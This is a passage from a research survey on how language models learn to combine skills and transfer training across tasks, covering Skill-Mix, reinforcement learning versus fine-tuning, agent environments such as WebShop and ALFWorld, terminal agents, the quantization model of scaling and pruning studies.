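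Missing skills can also be hard to notice if a developer tests only familiar combinations. When the imitation stage left out four functions, the model's final score was 96% rather than 98% on familiar three-step combinations, but 36% rather than 55% on new combinations.

### A theory of combinations and scale

Two years before the string experiments, Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argued that models become able to combine more skills simply by growing, without any practice at composition. Their starting point is a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that predicts a model's average error $L$ at guessing the next token:

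$$L(N,D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.61 represents the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The other two terms add up to the excess error, and making both $N$ and $D$ ten times larger cuts that error roughly in half.

The theory also assumes that understanding any passage requires a random set of skills, and that excess error shows up as wrong answers to questions about the passage. Its example is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To say who feared violence, a reader needs to work out what "they" refers to and know something about cause and effect, permits and demonstrations.

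Invented numbers can illustrate the main argument. Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages, which is good enough for reasonable competence at most single skills, and a model with ten times the parameters and training data misunderstands 5%. If we join the passages in twos, the larger model misunderstands some part of at most 10% of the joined passages. This matches the smaller model's error rate on single passages, but each joined passage needs twice as many skills, which we can group into random pairs. The same calculation therefore shows that the larger model is as competent at pairs of skills as the smaller one is at single skills. Another tenfold increase extends this to sets of four, and the next to sets of eight.

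There are far too many such sets for the training text to contain them all. So if the theory is right, a model trained only to predict text must become competent at combinations it has never seen.

Arora and Goyal's guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that skills occur at random. In real text, legal skills tend to appear with other legal skills, and a combination such as contract law and juggling may hardly ever occur. Arora and Goyal allow different kinds of text to have different mixtures of skills, but the mixing within each kind is still random. The guarantee also covers most combinations but not all, and it doesn't explain how a model combines skills.

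### Skill-Mix

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests this prediction with ordinary language. It uses a list of 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. Each prompt contains a randomly chosen topic and a few randomly chosen skills, and a model must write two or three sentences that use all of them. Another model grades the result.

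In one test, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism, which is an argument from what is usually true of a group. Its duellist called the fight a "dance with steel" and said that victory was as certain as an object falling to the ground. He said he was nimble, like most duellists of his reputation, and that only an uneven battlefield could defeat him. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to complete a test with four skills.

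Most models of the time failed to combine three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues estimate that at least a third of its correct five-skill answers combined skills and a topic that had never appeared together in its training text. The estimate is rough because OpenAI had not released that text, but it is consistent with the theory that larger models can combine more skills.

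A year later, some of the same researchers asked whether smaller models could learn to do this from examples. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, had GPT-4 write about 14,000 short texts that each used one, two or three skills. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. After SFT on these texts, the models had to combine other kinds of skills, such as logic and physical common sense, which they had practised only one at a time. The table gives the percentage of combinations for which at least one of three attempts earned full marks.

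| Model and training texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, before | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, single skills only | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, one to three skills | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B, before | 48 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B, single skills only | 64 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B, one to three skills | 86 | 49 | 26 | 13 |

Training on single skills made LLaMA-2 much better at those skills but hardly any better at combining three of them, a result similar to that of the string experiments. Training on pairs and triples made the models better at combining four skills and, for Mistral, five. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining. This goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers only the skills, and the numbers of skills, that occur together in training. GPT-4 wrote the training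 texts and graded the answers, so its grades might have favoured its own style, but the improvement was still large when Claude 3 Opus graded the answers instead.

These models learned to combine skills by imitation, which had failed for Yuan and colleagues. Imitation may have worked here because the models imitated a much stronger model, whereas the string model learned only from its own solutions. The tasks also differ. In Skill-Mix, a writer can fit a metaphor and a syllogism into a paragraph in almost any order, but in a string problem each step depends on the exact result of the previous one.

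### Later results

Most later work agrees that practice at combinations does more than practice at the parts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tested chains of insertions into five kinds of data structure. RL on single operations gave only marginal gains on chains, while RL on chains improved both single operations and chains. But accuracy fell sharply as the chains grew, because an early mistake makes the later steps wrong too. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also supports the idea that basic skills must come first. A one-billion-parameter Llama model that learned the basic skills and was then trained with RL on combinations scored 36.9% on the study's zero-shot test, compared with 10.5% for a version that only imitated solutions to combined problems.

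The evidence is weaker for the claim that RL creates new abilities. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) used four established tests of composition. One of them, SCAN, requires a model to turn commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into a list of actions, and its hardest version requires longer lists than any in training. On this version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 11.9% after SFT. RL raised the score to 18.5% with a reward for fully correct answers and 23.4% with partial credit. With ten attempts, all three versions of the model solved about 24%. RL had mostly made the model more likely to find on its first attempt an answer that it could already find within ten.

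Yuan and colleagues started from the same Llama model, so the difference must come from the tasks or the training. Kong and colleagues' experiments suggest one explanation. They found that RL helped least with new combinations when the imitation stage had already covered all the RL problems, and most when the two stages shared no problems. Fu and Liu seem to have used the same training set for both stages. If so, their model could probably already solve most of the RL problems when RL began, and had little left to learn from them.

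### From invented functions to real work

The training experiments all used small models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and mostly artificial tasks. Kong and colleagues looked for similar signs in ordinary maths by comparing Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version trained with more RL. The Thinking version's solutions to 643 problems included a wider variety of two- and three-step sequences. This fits their account, but a model that writes longer solutions would probably show more variety anyway.

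A greater difficulty is that nobody has a list of the basic skills behind a real job. Yuan and colleagues knew that their model had learned all 25 functions because they had taught it each one. When a model fails to close a company's monthly accounts, it may be unable to combine its skills, or it may lack a necessary one, such as matching payments to invoices. The same doubt applies to compositional explanations of how agents improve at using a computer terminal. Developers can reduce this doubt by testing the likely skills separately. If the model does well on each skill but fails the whole task, the string experiments suggest training it on a modest number of combinations. If it fails on one skill, it needs to learn that skill first, and practice at combining the others is unlikely to help.

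## Training in one interactive environment and testing in another

Even a model that has every skill a job requires must choose what to do at each step. To close a company's accounts, it has to open the right files, notice that a payment is missing, write to a supplier and change its plan when the reply arrives. An early mistake can spoil the rest of the work. The actions available and the background knowledge needed also differ between companies. An exam question tests very little of this. Training a model in one environment and testing it in another is closer to paid work, although most of the environments in these studies are simple games.

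### Five environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five text-based environments. In WebShop, the model searches an online shop for a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions with the help of a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts items from the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household tasks, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid and picks things up. WebShop allows only searching and clicking, while BabyAI has commands such as "turn right" and "toggle".

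The researchers used GRPO to train copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each copy in one environment and then tested it in all five. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores out of 100.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
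| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The copies gained 41 points on average in the environment they trained in and 3.4 points in the others. Fifteen of the 20 scores in untrained environments rose, but each environment had only 90 to 400 test tasks, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Training only on WebShop's easier tasks raised the model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

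Transfer between two environments could be much stronger in one direction than in the other. SearchQA training raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, while WebShop training raised the SearchQA score by 2.1. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and chose the wrong kind of product. The model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right item.

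Part of the asymmetry arises because SearchQA scores are hard to raise. Training in SearchQA raised SearchQA scores by only 14.9 points, while training in WebShop raised WebShop scores by 57.9. On WebShop, SearchQA training produced 32% of the gain that WebShop training did, and on SearchQA, WebShop training produced 14% of the gain that SearchQA training did. The asymmetry is smaller by this measure, but it remains. Xi and colleagues also point out that SearchQA and ALFWorld accept only strictly valid actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens."

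BabyAI scores, by contrast, rose after training in any of the other environments. Training on SearchQA raised them 61% as much as training on BabyAI itself. Answering questions can't teach a model much about moving around a grid, so the model probably learned something more basic, such as issuing valid commands and continuing until the task is done. Similarly, almost any training raised Qwen's maths scores.

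Training in BabyAI had a worse effect. The 7-billion-parameter model lost an average of 3.23 points in the other four environments, almost entirely because its WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. It gained an average of 1.8 points in the remaining three. Xi and colleagues think the WebShop score fell because the model came to rely on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at each step, and then struggled to choose valid actions without it.

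This explanation is plausible but incomplete. After the same training, the smaller model's score fell from 13.2 to 4.5 on ALFWorld but rose from 15.3 to 28.4 on WebShop, which gave it no such list either.

### One environment after another

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in two environments in turn, covering all 20 ordered pairs, because developers rarely stop after one environment. Training in the second environment lowered the score in the first by only two points on average. The largest loss was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after SearchQA training.

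In Xi and colleagues' experiments, models trained in one environment and then another did worse in the second than models trained only there in 15 of 20 cases. Across all 20, they scored an average of 2.3 points lower. These results don't really support the paper's conclusion that models trained in both environments do at least as well in the second. Training in the first environment usually gave no advantage by the end of training in the second. It may have helped the models learn faster, but final scores don't measure that.

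Training order had a large effect on the model's scores in some environments it never trained in. The model scored 40.6 in TextCraft after training in BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.0 after training in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with BabyAI helped because it is easier and gives more feedback. But training in BabyAI could also undo earlier transfer. Training in TextCraft had raised the WebShop score to 38.3, and further training in BabyAI lowered it to 23.0.

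The researchers also trained models in all five environments one after another, in a few different orders. These models performed about as well as one trained on a mixture of all five.

### Which environments do least harm

A Meta study from two months earlier, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), found mostly negative transfer. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck).

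The original model almost always failed in WebShop and ScienceWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models, one using a short period of RL in WebShop and the other using SFT on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld and the original model's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained copies of these models with RL in one environment at a time. In the other environments, 16 of the 18 scores they report fell.

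The table shows results for the starting model with SFT. The last column gives the average change, in percentage points, across the three environments not used in RL training.

| RL environment | Characters per observation | Average steps | Gain in that environment | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
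| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu and colleagues identify two properties of the training environment that seem to limit the damage. One is how much information each observation contains, which they measure in characters. The other is how much planning the tasks need, which they estimate from the average number of steps, counting each failure as 50 steps. ScienceWorld and Sokoban are fairly high on both, while WebShop needs less planning and ALFWorld gives less information. Realism mattered less, since training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, did less harm than training on ALFWorld's household tasks.

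Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, and three of them have almost the same average number of steps. The losses may also depend on how much the model learned, since training on ALFWorld produced both the largest gain and the largest loss elsewhere. To check this, the researchers trained the Sokoban model for twice as long. Its Sokoban gain rose to 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's gain, and its average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points. That loss was smaller than ALFWorld's but no smaller than WebShop's, so both the environment and the amount of learning probably matter.

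Liu and colleagues tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant details to the observations in half of the training attempts. A household task might mention a monitor showing a shopping page. The goal, the possible actions and the rewards stayed the same. Of 15 scores in other environments, 11 were higher than after ordinary training, three were lower and one was unchanged. The average improvement was 2.8 points.

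That is good evidence that distracting details help, though mostly by making scores fall less. Only one of the 15 scores ended above its level before RL. The experiment is weaker evidence about environments that are naturally rich in information, because the model may have learned to ignore irrelevant text, whereas a long product description contains details that the model needs.

SFT before RL also affected how much the model lost on other tasks. After RL in Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model without SFT, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model whose SFT had included WebShop. The SFT did not include Sokoban, and RL in WebShop lowered the Sokoban score of the model with SFT from 14.1% to 9.0%, while barely changing that of the model without it. This kind of SFT seems to protect the tasks it covers at the expense of others.

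*State2State* (2026) describes a kind of mid-training that may transfer better. The researchers explored ScienceWorld to collect target states and built the training around those states instead of human-written tasks. This training improved results in ALFWorld, while the same number of RL steps on the human-written tasks transferred little.

Writing out reasoning before each action also helped preserve performance in other environments. After training in ALFWorld, the model with SFT scored 30.5% in WebShop if it reasoned step by step during training and testing, and 1.0% if it didn't. Within ALFWorld, the model without SFT did slightly better without reasoning, at 77% compared with 73%. A developer who tested only in ALFWorld might therefore turn reasoning off and not notice that performance had dropped in other environments.

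The two studies got opposite results even with the same pair of environments. Training on ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' larger Qwen model by 5.7 points, but lowered the scores of Liu and colleagues' two Llama models by 7.8 and 19.2 points. The Llama models had already been trained on WebShop, so some of their drop was probably forgetting. The model family may also matter, as *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found with Qwen and Gemma.

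### Skills and behaviours in a terminal

In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) study models that work through a computer's terminal, typing commands and reading the output. They distinguish low-level skills, such as installing a package or searching a file, from behaviours that extend over several steps, such as checking a result before finishing. They propose an "agentic compositional generalization" hypothesis, in which text prediction and SFT supply most of the skills, while RL mainly shapes the behaviours that select and order them. The hypothesis extends the idea behind the string-function experiments to long tasks with feedback.

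If the hypothesis is right, RL on one kind of task should help with others, provided the model already has the skills those tasks need. Yao and colleagues tested this on about 300 held-out terminal tasks from eight categories. After SFT, the model solved 32.3% of them. RL on all eight categories raised this to 53.9%, and RL on four categories raised it almost as much, to 53.6%.

After RL on only debugging and systems tasks, the model still reached 49.2%. Its scores rose in all six categories left out of RL, on average by about four-fifths as much as with training on all eight. For example, its score on data tasks rose from 29.2% to 47.7%. It also trained in about 800 environments instead of 3,500, which may explain some of the remaining difference. This is much stronger transfer than Xi and colleagues found, but every task used the same terminal and many of the same commands.

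Another experiment supports the claim that skills must come first. Yao and colleagues used SFT to train two copies of Qwen3-8B on about 13,600 example attempts each. One copy's examples covered a narrow range of skills and almost never involved running Python programs or installing packages. The two copies scored about the same after SFT, but the one trained on broader examples did much better after RL.

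The evidence about what changes during RL is less direct. GPT-5.4 labelled which of 60 skills appeared in the model's attempts at 589 tasks. Skills that appeared together before RL mostly still appeared together afterwards (a correlation of 0.83), but which tasks used similar skills changed much more (0.27). The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but each task's list of skills came from a single attempt, so the lists could vary considerably by chance. Comparing two runs of the same model would show how much they vary.

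The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict whether an attempt had succeeded. They scored each classifier by the chance that it would rank a random success above a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5. After RL, a classifier that used behaviours scored 0.74, while one that used skills scored about 0.55. But a behaviour can predict success without causing it. Models that checked their work succeeded more often, yet rewarding them for checking made them check more without improving their results. Repetition may similarly be a sign that a model lacks a skill and is stuck, although penalising repetition did improve scores.

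*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) suggests that SFT may also have to teach some of the combining. When SFT included only single-step tasks, the model solved almost no two-step tasks after RL, even with 64 attempts at each. When SFT included some two-step tasks, RL raised the success rate within 64 attempts by 2.1 points, but the advantage disappeared by 512 attempts. This conflicts with the string-function result, in which RL taught a model to nest functions.

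### Fewer environments and better rewards

If RL shapes behaviour, training with a faulty check can instil bad habits that appear in other tasks. Yao and colleagues therefore developed a training recipe called RIVER, which starts by removing unsuitable environments. GPT-5.4 reviewed a public collection of 14,399 terminal environments and found problems in more than 60%. One task required a program written in C, but its check did not test which language was used. GPT-5.4 then attempted the remaining tasks, and the researchers discarded those it failed twice. They kept about 3,500 environments, roughly a quarter of the collection.

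The full recipe adds SFT for weaker models and a small penalty when a model repeats nearly the same command and gets nearly the same output. With this recipe, Qwen3-8B's average score on four terminal benchmarks rose from 5.7 to 12.5 after SFT and to 19.4 after RL.

To test whether the filtering helped, the researchers trained four newer Qwen models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the 3,500 environments. The gains from RL were on average 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than with training on the whole collection. These percentages compare gains rather than final scores, so a 106% larger gain would mean an improvement of about ten points instead of five.

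The results for the full collection came from its creators' report, so small differences in setup may have affected the comparison. The filter also missed many problems. Claude Opus 4.8 independently reviewed 15 of the environments that GPT-5.4 had judged sound and agreed about only six. It is still striking that training on a quarter of the environments worked better than training on all of them.

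Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, improved the reward without changing the environments. They worried that rewarding success alone also strengthens one-off solutions that happen to work. Their method finds sequences of actions that recur in successful attempts, such as exploring a room, taking an object, heating it and delivering it. A successful attempt then earns

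$$1 - \lambda \frac{n}{T}$$

where $n$ is the smallest number of known sequences needed to describe the attempt, $T$ is the maximum number of steps and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An eight-step solution made of two familiar sequences has $n=2$. If none of its steps belongs to a longer familiar sequence, it has $n=8$ and earns less. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised success rates both on tasks like those in training and on different ones.

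### Buying environments one at a time

Training in one environment can improve a model's performance in others. Surge AI trained the open model GLM 4.6 in a single simulated customer-support company. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports that the model's pass rate on new tasks there rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The model also gained between 4.5 and 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks. One of these covers retail customer service, which is close to the training, but another tests a wide range of software tools. Surge AI sells training environments, so it has an interest in finding transfer.

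Training on one kind of task doesn't always improve performance on others. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) found that RL on coding and web search alone did not improve performance on several tests involving other tools. RL on 1,827 machine-generated environments, covering tasks such as planning a trip, did improve it. Those environments contributed only 4,417 tasks to the final model's training, compared with about 75,000 for coding and search. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), however, found that RL for coding also improved other agent tasks, maths and general reasoning. But the report also describes a varied mixture of training environments, including general tool use, so it's not clear how narrow the training was.

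Adding training environments helps, at least up to a point. In *Agent-World* (2026), a model's average score on four sets of tool-use tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of environments went from zero to 1,978. Most of the improvement came from the first 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns and suggests that later environments repeated what the model had learned from earlier ones. Its evidence for this is weak, because it compares the gain from adding 25 environments with the gain from adding only ten.

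The size of the gain also depends on how similar the test environment is to the training environment. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a model on several families of generated problems. The model's average score rose by 0.56 on new problems from those families and by 0.63 on related families. On families that required a different kind of decision or restricted how the model could investigate, the gains were only 0.24 and 0.16.

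Developers can also build tasks that require several environments at once. *CrossEnv* (2026) compared training on such tasks with RL in single environments, starting from the same model. Training on combined tasks led to better results than training in single environments on three outside benchmarks, and made the model better at using the output of one tool in a later step. On one of the three benchmarks, the model trained on combined tasks only matched the original model, while training in single environments made the model worse.

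A lab can measure these effects before spending much on environments. Hua and colleagues, who trained the haggling model, also trained a separate model in each of five other negotiation and scheduling games and tested every model in all six. Training in one game with several issues to settle improved performance in nearly all the others. They used these results to choose an order for training a single model in all six games, and that model averaged 0.627 across them, about the same as the 0.619 that the six single-game models averaged in their own games. A lab could run the same tests with the model it plans to train and a small sample of each environment, then buy more of the environments that also improve performance elsewhere.

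## How skills depend on one another and share a network

When training on one task changes the score on another, the two tasks may rely on some of the same learned steps, or they may share only the network that has to hold both. It is hard to tell which from scores alone, so some researchers build small networks whose skills they know exactly, and others look at which weights and neurons a large model uses.

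### Skills as separate units

The clearest mathematical version of the separate-skills view comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network learns indivisible units, which they call quanta. A unit might be a single fact or a small procedure, such as continuing a numbered list. At any moment the network either has a unit or lacks it, and it learns the most often used units first. They also assume that use falls off according to a power law:

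$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)} \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of predictions that need the $k$-th most used unit, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that determines how steeply use declines. The constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each prediction needs exactly one unit, and the model's error is higher by a fixed amount whenever it lacks that unit. A model with the first $n$ units therefore has an excess error, above the lowest level it could ever reach, in proportion to the shares it is still missing:

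$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \propto n^{-\alpha} \text{ (approximately)}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the most used unit serves 61% of predictions, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. A model with the ten most used units lacks the one it needs for 5.8% of predictions, and a model with the top 20 lacks it for 3.0%, so doubling the number of units roughly halves the excess error. Real language models improve far more slowly. In the Pythia family of open models, error fell with model size at an exponent of about 0.083. If the number of units grows in proportion to size, halving the error would take a model more than 4,000 times as large.

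Michaud and his co-authors tried the idea on small networks that had to learn 500 puzzles at once. Each puzzle asked whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros included an odd or even number of ones. On each puzzle, the network made no progress for a while and then improved suddenly. These jumps came at different times, generally earlier for more common puzzles, and the average error fell smoothly. The 100th most common puzzle made up only about one in 1,800 examples, so solving it barely changed the average. In a similar experiment with 64 puzzles, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, found that the fall in average error was 22.6 times as drawn out as the fall on a typical puzzle.

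A smooth curve of overall progress is therefore not evidence of either a single growing ability or hidden jumps. On most individual tokens of ordinary text, Pythia's predictions improved at several model sizes. The quantization model can explain this if most tokens need several units, but "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" says that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. It calls the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably its riskiest.

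If most predictions do need several units, the quantization model is also closer to the shared-parts view than it first appears, because tasks can overlap even when the units are entirely separate. Calculating the price of 60 pencils and checking an invoice might both use the same unit for multiplication. Labs train for tasks rather than for individual units, so a developer who trains on the pencil problem would then improve invoice checking too.

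### Skills that need other skills

In the original quantization model, the units are also independent, so learning one doesn't make another easier or harder to learn. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) dropped this assumption in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Their puzzles again ask for parity, meaning whether a hidden set of digits contains an odd or an even number of ones. For example, in the string 101101, puzzle A depends on the first and fourth digits, which are both 1, so the answer is "even". Puzzle B depends on the second and sixth, which are 0 and 1, so the answer is "odd". The combined puzzle depends on all four digits, which contain three ones, so the answer is "odd". A network that can already solve A and B can combine their answers to get this one, because an even number plus an odd number is odd.

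The real experiment used 64 digits, plus extra digits at the start of the string that indicated which puzzle to solve. Each of four component puzzles depended on four of the 64 digits, and the combination depended on all 16. The network had to discover the relevant positions from examples. The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the components and the combination, in which only a fifth of the examples showed the combination. Of these, 27 learned the combination within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the combination alone learned it within two billion.

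A network gets almost no benefit from partial progress on a parity task. If it has found 15 of the 16 relevant digits, it still does no better than guessing, because the last digit can reverse the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four, so the four-digit components are much easier to find. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network computes the four component answers in its first layer and combines them in its second, which is no harder than computing the parity of four digits.

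Networks with two hidden layers learned the combination much faster than networks with one, which supports this explanation. But 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer also learned it, so the broader training must help in some other way too.

The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and say it isn't clear how strong such effects are in real tasks. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a library of text. Still, the experiment exposes a weakness in the argument from narrow gains. When 500 Excel tasks raise a model's Excel score, the model has already learned arithmetic, English and some programming, and the same tasks might have taught an untrained network nothing.

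Minniti and colleagues put this kind of dependence into a formula. A network tends to learn next the unit with the highest

$$\omega_q = \frac{p_q}{\kappa_q}$$

where $p_q$ is the share of examples that need unit $q$ and $\kappa_q$ is how hard the unit is to learn given what the network already has. Computing $x^8$ directly is hard, for instance, but a network that has learned to square numbers can do it by squaring three times.

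They tested the formula on small networks with pairs of puzzles, in which the answer to a "child" puzzle depended partly on the answer to its "parent". When the child was only 1.1 times as common in training as the parent, the networks learned the parent first and seemed to build on it. When the child was five times as common, they mostly learned the child first, apparently by a direct route that didn't use the parent. So whether two skills share a part may depend on the training mixture as well as the tasks. Very heavy practice on one task could produce a separate skill where more balanced practice would lead to a shared one. Nobody has yet tested this in large language models.

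There is some evidence that different language models learn skills in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through their first stage of training. They tested saved versions on simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and on composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Models reached a fixed level of accuracy on these tasks in a similar order, even across families trained on different text, with an average correlation of 0.81. They learned the composite task no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases, before one component in 19, and before both in three.

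The exceptions are a problem for a strict hierarchy, because a model that can do a composite task before its parts is probably not building the skill from those parts, at least as the tests measure them. The 54 cases where the parts came first aren't conclusive either, because composite tasks are harder and we would expect them to come later anyway.

Liu and colleagues found better evidence inside the models. They compared the internal activity that different tasks produced just before the model answered, and used the most similar tasks to predict how accuracy on a composite task would develop. The predictions were good when other composite tasks were available, but the average error rose by 13.5 percentage points when only simple tasks could be used. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their components lack, which fits the finding that combining skills is partly a skill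 of its own.

A network can learn two skills in a strict order even if neither builds on the other. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned two unrelated parity puzzles, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer puzzle took only about twice as long to learn, although its frequency would suggest about ten times, and progress on it became rapid only after the network had finished learning the common one. In a simplified model of this effect, the puzzles compete for the same updates. The common one determines the direction in which almost every weight moves until the network has solved it, and only then can the rarer one have much influence.

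### Looking for a skill's neurons

If each skill had its own place in the network, a developer could cut that skill out. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tried this by pruning, or deleting neurons, the small units that each combine many inputs into one number and pass it on. Their network had learned two families of parity puzzles that depended on entirely different digits. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first family's combined puzzle, then briefly trained the remaining network on that puzzle alone. The retraining was too short to teach the puzzle from scratch, so any recovery meant that part of the original mechanism had survived.

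Even after deleting as many neurons as they could without damaging the first family, the researchers could usually recover some of the second. If each family had used separate neurons, this procedure should have removed the second completely. Some neurons mattered to both families, so deleting them to remove one would have damaged the other. But the result varied with a network's random starting weights, and in some networks the pruning did remove the second family permanently.

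The two families have no digits in common, so no step learned for one would be useful for the other. The network still came to use some of the same neurons for both. Finding that two skills share neurons therefore doesn't show that they share steps that would let training on one improve the other.

The mixing wasn't necessary either. The researchers trained the network further on the first skill, with a penalty that pushed it to use fewer neurons. They could then prune more heavily, and brief retraining on the first skill did not bring back the second, however many neurons they had deleted. Ordinary training doesn't reward keeping skills in separate places.

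They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to specialise it in Python code. Deleting the neurons that seemed least important to Python worked better at first than deleting neurons at random, but after moderate retraining the two versions did equally well. So the model doesn't appear to have one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else. This conclusion is tentative because the method of choosing neurons was simple and the researchers didn't test what else the pruned models could do.

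Pruning could eventually help decide between the three views. If a model's apparent generality comes from a large collection of task-specific mechanisms, researchers should be able to transfer the relevant ones into a small, strong specialist model. Michaud and colleagues point out that this could be much harder if intelligence comes from a single unified algorithm.

### How much of the network reinforcement learning changes

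A separate compartment for a skill might also show up in the weights that training changes. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only about 5 to 30% of the weights had changed. Supervised fine-tuning typically changed 85% or more. When they repeated one model's reinforcement learning but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% after the original run.

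Reinforcement learning changed few weights, but they were scattered through nearly every part of the network, so it doesn't seem to store a new skill in a small compartment and leave the rest of the model alone. The number is small partly because of how computers store weights. Models commonly use bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a single update is lost to rounding if it is smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For example, if the training algorithm computed a change of 0.001 to a weight of 0.5, the stored weight would stay the same.

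Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, remeasured the changes with a method suited to this format. Reinforcement learning had left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, a lower range than in the earlier study, while SFT had left at most 19% unchanged. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they made each update larger, so that fewer changes were lost to rounding. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the changes spread to more weights as training continued.

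Reinforcement learning makes smaller changes than ordinary SFT, but this seems to have little to do with how narrow the skill is. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT also left about 90% of weights unchanged when a model learned from its own successful answers. They think the main reason is that the model was trained on text it was already likely to write. Huan and colleagues also attribute the better transfer in their maths experiment to on-policy training.

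The location of the changed weights is more informative than their number. If maths and code had their own weights, training on each should change different ones. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on maths, code or a mixture. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights in two models overlapped by about 0.58, on a scale where 1 means identical sets and chance would give between 0.37 and 0.47. Which weights changed seemed to depend more on the starting model than on the subject.

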